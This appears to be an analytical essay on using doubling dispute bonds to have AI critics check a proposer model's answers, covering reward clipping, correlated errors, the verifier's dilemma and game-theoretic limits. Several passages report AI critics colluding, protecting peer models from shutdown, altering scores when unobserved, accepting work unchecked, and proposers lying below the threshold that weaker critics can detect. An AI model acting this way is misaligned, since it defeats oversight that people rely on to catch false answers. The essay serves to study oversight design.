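The proposer also earns 4 when somebody disputes a true answer, but nothing when a true answer goes unchallenged. Training could therefore favour true answers that look false. This could matter with critics that make mistakes, though it doesn't in the proof, where nobody disputes the truth. To avoid the problem, the designer can burn the 4 instead of paying it to the proposer.

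### How training can undo the doubling

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase its expected reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes. A model that has learned to maximise this reward acts as if it were risk neutral, whether or not it values anything the way a person values money. This suits the proof, because at a 40% return the challenger needs to be 71% sure of winning whether the bond is 20 or 20,480.

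Doubling produces rewards of very different sizes. A bond of 10,240 counts as much as 512 bonds of 20, so a few long disputes can dominate training and make it unstable. Developers often clip large rewards, replacing anything beyond a limit with the limit itself. If they clip at +1 and −1, every bond of 2.5 or more gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whether the bond is 20 or 10,240. Disputing then raises the model's expected reward whenever its confidence is above 50%.

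Rescaling can have the same effect. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, the model attempts each question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the model posts a bond of 20 in half the attempts and stays silent in the rest. If the dispute succeeds, the rewards of 8 and 0 become +1 and −1. If it fails, the rewards of −20 and 0 become −1 and +1. Winning 8 now counts as much as losing 20, which again lowers the threshold to 50%. A bond of any other size gives the same rescaled rewards.

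Dividing rewards by a different number for each question causes the problem, so a designer should divide them all by one constant instead. Subtracting the average is harmless.

Capping only the losses is worse, because bluffing becomes more attractive as the bonds rise. Suppose a model can lose at most 10 but keeps all its winnings. At a 40% return, a model that posts a bond of 16 risks 10 to win 6.4, so it needs to be 61% sure. With a bond of 32, it risks 10 to win 12.8 and needs to be only 44% sure.

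| Bond | Confidence needed with no cap | Losses capped at 10 | Gains and losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 16 | 71% | 61% | 61% |
| 32 | 71% | 44% | 50% |
| 64 | 71% | 28% | 50% |
| 128 | 71% | 16% | 50% |

The rules can also cap a model's losses. If a model with 10 points left can post a bond of 64 on credit, it can lose only 10. Similarly, an operator who can abandon an indebted account and open a new one can lose only what was in the old account. Outside training, the contract should therefore collect the whole bond in advance.

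### Running out of money

Collecting bonds in advance creates a different problem, because an honest challenger may not have enough to post the next one. Suppose a liar stakes 10 on a false answer and an honest challenger disputes it with 20. The liar posts 40, the challenger 80 and the liar 160. The next bond is 320, which would bring the challenger's total to 420. If the challenger started with only 400, the false answer wins, even if the liar had no more than the 210 already staked.

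If the first stake is 10 and the final judge steps in at a bond of 10,240, a lone challenger needs 6,820 to be sure of not being outbid. That covers each of the challenger's bonds up to 5,120, after which the liar's next bond would bring in the judge. A liar who attacks ten questions at once ties up ten times as much of the challenger's money.

Limited budgets also make it cheaper to bribe holders not to dispute. Williams and Peterson calculate that bribing all of them costs at least aBn, where a is the return rate, B is the bond and n is the number of separate holders or coalitions that can each post the whole bond. They add that the bribe grows as the bonds double, but it can shrink if few enough holders can afford the larger bonds. For example, if the return rate is 40% and 100 holders can post 20 but only two can post 320, the minimum bribe falls from 800 in the first round to 256 in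 the fifth.

The standard reply is to let challengers pool their money, as Augur does. During training, models don't need to pool, because the designer can let their balances go negative as long as the full loss still counts in the reward. In deployment, pooling can work if models have separate funds and can show each other why an answer is false before the round ends. A critic should find contributors quickly if it can demonstrate a password leak, but will have trouble if it has only a hunch.

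Ten copies of one model can afford the bond by pooling their funds, but they may all be making the same mistake. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found this kind of similarity in auctions where people and language models, as sellers, set the lowest price they would accept. The models earned more in total, but their prices varied less than people's, both between models and from one decision to the next. Liars can pool their money too, so pooling favours the truth only if contributors expect the final judge to get the answer right.

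### What happens when models bet

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave three language models play money and had them bet on whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. Each run began with 1,000,000 coins, and the balance carried over through four rounds. The models could stake between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction, at even odds, and received the results of their predictions after each round. In control runs, they made the same predictions without betting.

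Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .089). The size of the bets was more informative, as the table shows. Its last column gives the average profit the same record would earn at the bond game's 40% return.

| Coins staked | Bets | Correct | Profit per coin at a 40% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% | 0.03 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% | 0.06 |
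| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% | 0.25 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% | 0.38 |

These figures suggest that a model's choice of stake can reveal how sure it is, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can spot a particular wrong answer. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Someone who always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, which is above the average for the betting runs. The models may mostly have been learning which of the six to trust, whereas a critic has to find the errors of a proposer that is usually right.

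The models also did not bet like the risk-neutral players in the proof. Their instructions were to maximise their final balance, and a risk-neutral player with favourable bets would stake everything each round, putting the maximum on the surest ones. That would mean at least 360 bets of 100,000 over the nine runs, but the models made only 170 bets of 40,000 or more. Spreading the money protected them from ruin, which is sensible for a player with a budget but not risk-neutral. In three runs, a model slightly overspent its budget, so the software should enforce the limit.

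Todasco's models bet on answers that other models had given. A proposer stakes on its own answer, which may be harder for it to judge. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, they added up to 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when it presented the answer as a user's. A designer could therefore tell a proposer that its answer is somebody else's before asking how much to stake. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found that debaters' private "bets" on winning also rose as their debates went on, but these were only statements of confidence, and debaters lost nothing if they were wrong.

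Auction experiments put models under less pressure than a long dispute would. Zhu and colleagues found that older models bid slightly too low. They ran each auction separately, with three bidders and a fresh prompt, and no bidder had a past loss to recover or a budget to protect.

### Raising the stakes after a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested how models bet after losing. Six models played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. They started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of its games. When the models chose bets between $5 and $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games. After one loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58%. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10%, only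 because the balance had shrunk.

A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, showed which freedom mattered.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model chooses one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to $100 | 80% |

With a fixed bet, the model usually stopped after its first loss, and in many games it never bet at all. Dispute bonds resemble fixed bets in that the rules set the size of each bond and the model only decides whether to post it. But the rules also double the bond every time someone overturns the model's answer. No model in this experiment faced a compulsory doubling, so a designer would have to test it separately. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the harm from variable bets. Asking them to set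 their own profit goals roughly doubled bankruptcies in a related investment game.

Escalation of commitment is the habit of putting more money into a failing project because of what has already been spent on it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for it over 6,500 trials. The model or a predecessor first invested in one of a company's two divisions. After learning how that division had done, the model divided another $20 million between the two. Acting alone, the model showed no sign of escalation. It gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million when it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had.

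The result reversed when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals. They escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another version, the prompt cast the model as an executive whose career, reputation and stock options depended on the failing division, and the model gave that division 69% of the money on average. That prompt combined so many pressures that it is unclear which mattered, and an executive with those stock options might have had a selfish reason to keep investing.

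These results suggest that pooled bonds are risky when models discuss a dispute before funding it, because they may talk each other into continuing. It would be safer for each model to decide on its contribution alone, after seeing the evidence but not the other models' decisions.

A test for escalation of commitment in the bond game also needs a different baseline. In Barkett and colleagues' scenario, the money already spent was gone, so it gave no reason to continue. But a challenger who has already posted a dispute bond needs less confidence to justify disputing again, so only disputes made with confidence below that lower threshold are evidence of a bias.

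### GenLayer's operators and their models

The blockchain GenLayer is the closest working example of language models settling disputes with money at stake. Each validator is a computer that runs a language model. One validator proposes a result, and the others work on the same question and vote on the result. If a majority accepts it, anyone can post a bond to appeal. Each appeal doubles the panel of validators, and appeals can continue until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. GenLayer rewards appellants who are correct, and those who are wrong may lose their bond.

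The stakes behind the validators belong to people. An operator must stake at least 42,000 GEN, the network's token. According to GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles*, the operator also sets up the validator with a suitable model. Other token holders can each add 42 GEN or more to an operator's stake. They share the rewards and penalties but don't run the validator or configure its model. The model loses nothing when GenLayer confiscates part of the stake.

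It is unclear whether operators lose money for wrong verdicts. GenLayer's page on penalties lists only missed deadlines for carrying out transactions and handling appeals, but a founding member told DL News that the network penalises incorrect decisions. Encapsulate's *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet*, which describes one of GenLayer's test networks, reports that validators gain or lose depending on whether they side with the majority. That would bring back the payment rule Williams and Peterson set out to avoid.

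An operator paid for agreeing with the majority does best to run whatever model most other operators run, even if a less popular one is more accurate. GenLayer justifies its voting with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group's majority vote is more likely to be right than a single member's if each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If operators converge on one model, their errors are no longer independent, and doubling the panel mostly adds more votes from the same model.

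GenLayer also uses influence as a stake. A validator's chance of joining a panel depends on the square root of its stake, with the operator's own tokens counting for 50% more than other people's. A validator that loses half its stake therefore loses about 29% of its selection weight. The square root is meant to limit the power of large holders, but an operator with enough tokens can get around it by splitting a stake equally between two validators, which gives them 41% more weight in total. Both validators can run the same model.

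Operators who lose money for errors have a reason to choose better models and prompts, and to replace models that keep failing. But a frozen model will answer the next question just as it would have without the penalty. Operators who want the loss to change the model itself have to turn it into training reward, and then they face the same problems with clipping, rescaling and capped losses.

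## Finding a challenger with no stake in the false answer

The proof for doubling bonds relies on a zero-stake challenger, someone with no tokens on the false outcome. Williams and Peterson assume that players already know the truth, so having no stake is enough for a player to dispute the false outcome. An AI critic doesn't start with that knowledge, so besides gaining nothing if the false answer stands, it must be willing to check the answer and must not make the same mistake as the proposer.

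One challenger has to meet all of these conditions on the same question. Suppose a model submits a program as secure when it leaks passwords. One critic would report the leak but never reads the code. Another reads the code but has the same blind spot as the model that wrote it. A third sees the leak, but its training rewards it when the program ships. The false answer still wins, even though all three are zero-stake challengers with no token on it.

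### Critics that gain from silence

Suppose a developer uses copies of one model as proposer and challenger, and trains them on the sum of their rewards. With a first stake of 10 and a return of 40%, if the challenger successfully disputes a false answer, the proposer loses 10 and the challenger gains 8, a combined loss of 2. They lose nothing if the false answer goes undisputed, so training will teach the challenger not to dispute false answers.

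Sharing weights with the model it challenges does not by itself give a challenger a stake in the false answer. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because training credits each side's moves only for that side's result. A developer can similarly reward the challenger only for its own disputes.

Separate rewards can still fail if the same two models keep swapping roles over many training questions. If each disputes the other's false answers, each loses 10 as proposer for every 8 it wins as challenger, whereas neither loses anything if both stay silent. The burn deters staged disputes, but it also makes staying silent the better option for both models. Pairing models at random and hiding the proposer's identity would make this collusion harder to sustain.

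An attacker can also bribe challengers to stay silent. By Williams and Peterson's bribery formula, silencing n challengers in the first round, where the bond is 2d, costs at least 2adn, or 8 per challenger in the example above. If a false answer is worth 1,000 to the attacker, bribing every challenger loses money once more than 125 independent challengers can afford the bond.

However, a coalition counts only once toward n. Suppose 200 copies of one model act together. Only one of them could have posted the bond, so the group gives up 8 by staying silent, and the bribe needed falls from 1,600 to 8. An attacker may not need money, since a misleading passage that persuades one copy to ignore an error will probably persuade the other 199. A designer should count all copies of one model as n = 1, however many accounts they hold.

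Different models can also collude without being told to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes to their prompts strongly affected how high prices went. In the simulated market of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer were instructed only to maximise profit, and they used an optional chat channel to form cartels. Choosing critics from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will act independently.

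Cutting off communication between models may not be enough to prevent collusion either. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* covers plain-language agreements and hidden messages, but also tacit coordination, which models can learn from each other's behaviour. Dispute bonds are especially vulnerable to tacit coordination because colluders only have to leave a false answer unchallenged.

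In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel during a cooperative task. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude unprompted. But agents that planned to collude often didn't do it, so an overseer should judge critics by the errors they report as well as by their messages.

Models may also protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being given that goal. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect and found it stronger when the models had worked well together before. It found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal, so the cause may be a general reluctance to do harm rather than a specific tendency to protect other models. Either would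 make a critic a poor challenger. A designer could reduce the risk by not telling critics who the proposer is or what will happen to it if it loses.

None of these experiments used dispute bonds. They are good evidence that collusion can arise without anyone planning it, but they don't show how often critics would collude in this game.

### Critics that miss the same errors

A critic with no reason to stay silent still won't challenge a false answer that it believes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) indicates how often this might happen by comparing models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset,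 with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

If the proposer and the critic choose the same wrong answer, the critic has nothing to dispute. If they choose different wrong answers, the critic may dispute in favour of its own and lose the bond.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for agreement due to chance:

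similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each one with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

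Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the similar models were more accurate, but the effect remained after controlling for accuracy. If the final judge is a model, it should therefore differ from the proposer as well as from the critics.

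Newer work suggests that large panels contain little independent judgment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

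Dispute bonds don't need most critics to be right, because a single critic that is right can take a false answer to the judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. Bonds let a model that is right challenge a false answer even when it is outvoted, but it still has to be more than 71% confident of winning while most of the others may disagree with it.

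Dispute bonds can't help when every critic is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that they all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. On graduate-level science questions that required a written answer, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, so the true rates could be lower.

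Chen also proved that the overlap between pairs of models does not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose each of five critics catches 60% of a proposer's errors. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same error about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if one error in five is invisible to all of them and each catches three quarters of the rest, each still catches 60%, while the group misses about 20%.

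| Number of critics | Missed if critics are independent | Missed if one error in five is invisible to all | Missed if errors range smoothly from obvious to subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% | 18% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% | 6% |

In the last column, n critics together miss a share 2/(3n + 2) of errors. The last two columns have the same miss rates for one critic and for any pair, and in both the correlation between two critics' misses is 0.375, close to Kohli's figure. But going from five critics to ten nearly halves the missed errors in the last column and doesn't reduce them in the column before it. A designer who tests critics only in pairs cannot tell which column applies.

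### Why accurate proposers go unchecked

Checking an answer takes work, and a challenger earns nothing from it if the answer is true. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes it in Bitcoin, where the people whose computers maintain the record of transactions may be tempted not to check each other's work. In July 2015 the problem temporarily disrupted the whole network.

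If a check costs 1 and a successful dispute pays 8, checking is profitable only when more than 12.5% of answers are false. That threshold rises to about 21% if the critic catches only 60% of errors, and higher still if another challenger might post the bond first. So as a proposer becomes more accurate, critics lose the incentive to check for its remaining errors unless the designer raises the payout.

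A proposer that lies deliberately can take advantage of this. If nobody checks, it gains by lying more often, but once more than 12.5% of its answers are false, checking becomes profitable again. With a single challenger who never misses an error, the game settles at 12.5% false answers. If the proposer gains 5 from an undetected lie and loses 10 when caught, the challenger has to check a third of the answers to make lying no better than honesty.

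Raising the proposer's penalty to 20 makes the outcome worse if the challenger still earns only 8. The challenger then needs to check only a fifth of the answers, but 12.5% of answers are still false, so the share that are false and go unnoticed rises from 8.3% to 10%. To reduce the number of lies, a designer has to raise the challenger's profit or lower the cost of checking.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem between two agents with the same weights. In each of ten episodes, the agents completed separate tasks and then judged each other's work. The rules let an agent accept work only after receiving a complete log of it, but the logs were too long for the message limit, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. Because 87% of the work was correct, the feedback usually marked these rejections as wrong. The agents learned to accept each other's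 work without checking it, and on average both did so in 65% of episodes.

An extra penalty for accepting bad work would not reliably solve this. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty has to exceed (4p − 2)/(1 − p), where p is the share of work that is correct. This is about 11 when p is 87%, and 196 when p is 99%. Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depended on whether they had the log, so that an agent lost a point for accepting work without it, even if the work was correct. The rate at which both accepted without evidence fell to 1%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks.

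Truebit, a system for running large computations on behalf of blockchains, handled the verifier's dilemma differently. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) explains that the original design sometimes planted an error on purpose and offered a jackpot for finding it. If 1% of answers contain a planted error and finding one pays 100, a challenger earns an average of 1 per check, enough to cover a check costing 1 even if the proposer never makes a mistake. The designer still pays about 1 per answer on average, but only to challengers who find an error.

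With AI critics, planted errors work only if they look like the proposer's real ones. A critic could recognise a planted error if another model wrote it in a different style, if it contradicts the surrounding text, or if it comes from a public test set. It could also recognise a kind of error that the proposer never makes, such as a wrong digit in otherwise perfect arithmetic. Training would then reward the critic for spotting signs of planting, which may take much less work than checking the answer.

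Real errors that someone has already caught are better errors to plant, provided the critic has not seen them in training. But they can't show whether a critic would find errors that everyone has missed so far.

A critic may also behave well only when it suspects a test. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes critics that graded other models accurately when they thought people were watching, but sometimes altered the scores when they thought nobody was. A high score on planted errors is therefore reassuring only if the critic cannot tell the tests from ordinary work.

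The 2018 Truebit proposal drops planted errors and instead requires several chosen participants to each submit an answer, so nobody can save effort by staying silent. A dispute begins if their answers differ. An overseer could similarly ask critics to answer the question before showing them the proposer's answer. This multiplies the computation required, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

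### Choosing the challengers

**Separate training** mainly addresses conflicts of interest. The developer can reward the critic for its own disputes, keep it from learning who the proposer is, and never reward it because a particular answer won. This is fairly easy, so there is little reason not to do it. But if the developer builds both models from the same base model, the critic may share many of the proposer's blind spots.

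**Using different developers** helps with shared errors, but less than it might seem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates. Errors from repeated attempts by one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for attempts by different models. Another model is therefore more useful than another copy, but its errors are far from independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of errors that two critics both miss as

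m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each misses and r is the correlation between their misses. They used classifiers that read models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced r from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type it rose slightly.

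Improving the critics' accuracy can help more than lowering the correlation between their errors. By the formula, two critics that each miss 40% of errors will both miss the same 25% or so when r is 0.36, and about 22% when r is 0.26. If r stays at 0.36 but each critic misses only 30%, they will both miss about 17%.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had produced the files found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review from another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer.

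There is also evidence that strong models can make different errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models from different developers overlapped by only 16% to 21% when they checked whether work met a list of requirements. But those errors include both false alarms and missed faults, and some models were too strict while others were too lenient. Only missed faults let a false answer through, and the overlap in those could be higher. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence directly, and again after every model update, because developers train on much of the same public data.

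Fixed pay for checking removes the cost that discourages challengers, but a critic can collect it without looking, so the designer should require evidence of checking, as Luo and colleagues did. Their automatic test confirmed only that the log had arrived, so planted errors would still be useful for testing whether the agent had read it carefully. During training, a designer can avoid the dilemma by not charging the critic for the computing it uses. After training, the operator pays for that computing and may save money by making the critic check less.

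**Human challengers** are the best protection against errors that all the models share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Kohli estimated that human panels contained about twice as many independent votes as panels of models, although the correct answers in that test were the majority view of 100 people. People also have blind spots, especially when a model's work is beyond their expertise.

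Dispute profits alone would rarely pay for a person's time. If a check costs 50 and 5% of answers are false, a person who catches every error breaks even only if the first stake is at least 1,250. A designer already needs random checks of undisputed answers to estimate the true error rate, and paying people a fixed fee for those checks would be cheaper. The checks can also reveal errors that every model missed, which adding more models to the pool cannot do.

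## Whether challengers can rely on one another to act

The doubling-bond proof works only if one player is willing to dispute a false answer and the other players expect that dispute. Williams and Peterson assume it is common knowledge that such a player exists.

The assumption matters most for players who hold tokens on the false outcome, because they want to post the bond themselves only if they are certain there will be a dispute. Williams and Peterson present this as a safeguard, since the oracle no longer depends on a single reporter, but it works only while everyone is sure that this reporter is there.

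Common knowledge also supports each step of reasoning backward from the last round. Players in round nine have to predict what players in round ten will do, players in round eight have to predict what players in round nine will predict, and so on, so a ladder of ten rounds needs about ten levels of prediction. That is far fewer than common knowledge requires, but still a lot to expect of people or models that doubt each other's judgment.

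### What a challenger can do alone

In the last round, a zero-stake challenger who is sure that an answer is false, and that the final judge will agree, doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. In earlier rounds, it can still act alone if it can afford to answer every bond the liar posts. If the first stake is 10 and the judge steps in at 10,240, the challenger needs 6,820 to do this.

The proposer's honesty doesn't require common knowledge either. Suppose a false answer would bring the proposer 100 if it stood and cost 10 if somebody overturned it. The proposer would expect to lose by lying if they thought the chance of being overturned was above 91%. The other players' beliefs about each other matter only if they change that chance.

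Without common knowledge, players with tokens on the false outcome may stay silent, and so may challengers with little money. Suppose a challenger can pay only the first bond of 20, and a liar answers every bond on the true side with a larger one. At a 40% return, the challenger gains 8 if other players post all the remaining bonds on the true side, and loses 20 if they miss one. The table shows how likely each later bond must be for the challenger to break even, assuming the players decide independently and the judge is always right.

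| Bond that brings in the judge | Later bonds needed on the true side | Chance needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 71% |
| 640 | 2 | 85% |
| 2,560 | 3 | 89% |
| 10,240 | 4 | 92% |

The liar must also post more on a longer ladder, and needs 13,650 in all to reach the judge at a bond of 10,240. But a poor challenger must trust more people to act. A designer can avoid this problem by giving at least one challenger enough money for the whole ladder.

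### Why private confirmations may not help

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that two players may fail to act together even after confirming their plans many times. His argument also applies to two critics who can overturn a false answer only by acting together. Each gains 8 if both act against a false answer, and a critic that acts alone loses 20. Most answers are true, and a critic loses money by acting against a true one.

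Only the first critic checks the answer. If it finds an error, its computer e-mails the second critic's computer. The two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each critic sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

1. A second critic that receives nothing stays silent, because the answer is probably true.
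2. Suppose the first critic sends one message and hears nothing back. Either its message got lost or the reply did, and the first is slightly more likely because it had to happen before any reply. So there is a 50.3% chance that the second critic received nothing and will stay silent. Acting pays only if the chance of company is above 71%, so the first critic stays silent too.
3. A second critic that sends one confirmation and hears nothing back faces the same odds about the first critic. It also stays silent.

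The same argument applies however many messages the critics exchange, so neither ever acts, even though about 100 messages go out on average before one gets lost and both critics almost always know about the error. Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that people would behave this way, and they probably wouldn't, but a model that reasoned the game through to the end might.

Economists also use a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. In the e-mail exchange, the error does not become common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages arrive.

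A public notice works much better. Suppose each critic has a 95% chance of seeing it, independently of the other. A critic that sees it is 95% sure that the other has too, so the error is common 0.95-belief whenever both see it. If each plans to act on seeing the notice, a critic that acts earns 6.6 on average. Staying silent together is still an equilibrium, because neither critic gains by acting alone.

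Everyone can see a posted dispute bond, so a later challenger knows that an earlier one has acted. When users pool money for a bond, Augur returns it if they don't raise enough. This refund means a contributor loses nothing by being the only one to pay, so the e-mail argument fails at its first step.

### When a critic defers to the proposer

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) studies a game in which a challenge is supposed to expose a lie. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but no court can check. The buyer announces a value and pays that price unless the seller challenges. The seller may challenge an announcement of 10, and the buyer must then pay a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6.

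A buyer who lied accepts the offer, because paying 6 for a good worth 14 leaves 8, while refusing leads to a coin toss for the good, worth only 7. When the buyer accepts, the seller collects the fine and the price, 15 in total. An honest buyer refuses, because the coin toss is worth 5 and the offer only 4, and the seller then has to pay 9. The seller therefore challenges only lies, so the buyer tells the truth.

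Now suppose that both values are equally likely, that the seller misjudges the good about 1% of the time, and that the buyer does so once in 10,000 times. The seller thinks the good is worth 14 but hears the buyer announce 10. If the seller expects buyers to be honest, the seller should be 99.5% sure that the good is worth 10, and so doesn't challenge. A buyer who foresees this will lie, so honesty cannot be an equilibrium. Shrinking the errors towards zero doesn't restore an equilibrium close to honesty, as long as the buyer remains so much better informed.

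A critic overseeing a stronger model is in the seller's position. Suppose a critic judges yes-or-no answers correctly 90% of the time, and the proposer is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the proposer is wrong only 8% of the time, so the critic should stay silent. Disputing becomes profitable for this critic only once about 22% of the proposer's answers are false, so a proposer could lie on one question in five without giving the critic a reason to object. The critic needs evidence that doesn't depend on its general accuracy, such as an input that makes the program leak.

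Aghion and colleagues also found an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges. It arises under a slightly different pattern of errors, in which the player who sees low quality is usually right when the two disagree. The seller expects the buyer to refuse any offer after a challenge, because the buyer would treat the challenge as a sign that the good is poor. The seller would then lose between 2 and 4 by challenging, but earns 10 by staying silent. Because sellers never challenge, their expectation that buyers would refuse is never tested.

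They proved that tiny doubts can create bad equilibria in any game of this kind that has finitely many moves and enforces a rule that is not "Maskin monotonic". Under a Maskin monotonic rule, new facts change the required outcome only if they make somebody like the old outcome less compared with some alternative. The pricing rule fails this test because it requires a price of 14 when the good turns out to be worth 14, even though nobody likes a sale at 10 any less.

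*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that the theorem allows too many kinds of doubt, because people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. This objection is fair for buyers but less helpful for AI outputs, where the doubt is about whether an answer is true. A more important limit is that the theorem covers only rules with no direct check of the facts. A dispute that ends with a test or a proof checker includes such a check, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. The theorem is more worrying when the final judge is another group of players.

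### Reporting schemes that tolerate doubt

Mueller-Frank and Xiong (2025), in *On the Robustness of Blockchain-Based Oracle Mechanisms*, ask which oracles still work when reporters are almost certain of the facts and of each other's beliefs. They require an oracle to return the truth in every equilibrium where slight doubts change behaviour only slightly.

Their first result is that no scheme passes if the oracle pays its reporters in a coin whose price doesn't depend on whether the oracle's answer is true, such as one tied to the dollar. Suppose everyone reports Yes when the truth is Yes, and nobody can earn more by changing their report. If the truth is No, the same reports earn the same dollars, so everyone can still report Yes and nobody can earn more by switching to No.

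For trained reporters, a reward for agreeing with each other works like those dollars. A panel that agrees on a convenient falsehood earns the same reward as one that agrees on the truth, so some of the reward has to come from answers that somebody has checked.

A coin that loses value when the oracle gives a false answer can solve this problem, but not under ordinary voting. Mueller-Frank and Xiong proved that if everyone reports at once and the scheme uses no randomness, a solution requires a dictator, meaning one reporter whose answer always wins. The theorem assumes that an extra vote for the winning answer never makes it lose and, when there are more than two possible answers, that the scheme treats them all alike.

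The argument is simplest when reporters answer Yes or No. If no single reporter could change a unanimous result, nobody would have a reason to break from a unanimous lie. So somebody, say Ann, must be able to defeat a unanimous Yes by reporting No, and somebody must be able to defeat a unanimous No by reporting Yes. If the second person were Bob rather than Ann, Ann's No and Bob's Yes would both have to win when they disagreed, which is impossible. Ann must therefore be able to do both. For an overseer, this amounts to trusting one model and ignoring the rest of the panel.

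Choosing one report at random avoids a permanent dictator. The oracle pays every reporter the same number of coins, and the coins are worth less if the chosen answer is false. Telling the truth is then a dominant strategy, because a report matters only if the oracle chooses it. But with ten reporters, a single liar makes the oracle return a false answer 10% of the time. Every robust scheme with simultaneous reports has some version of this weakness. Random choice is better suited to training, where it amounts to grading each model on its own answer, than to deciding whether to release a program.

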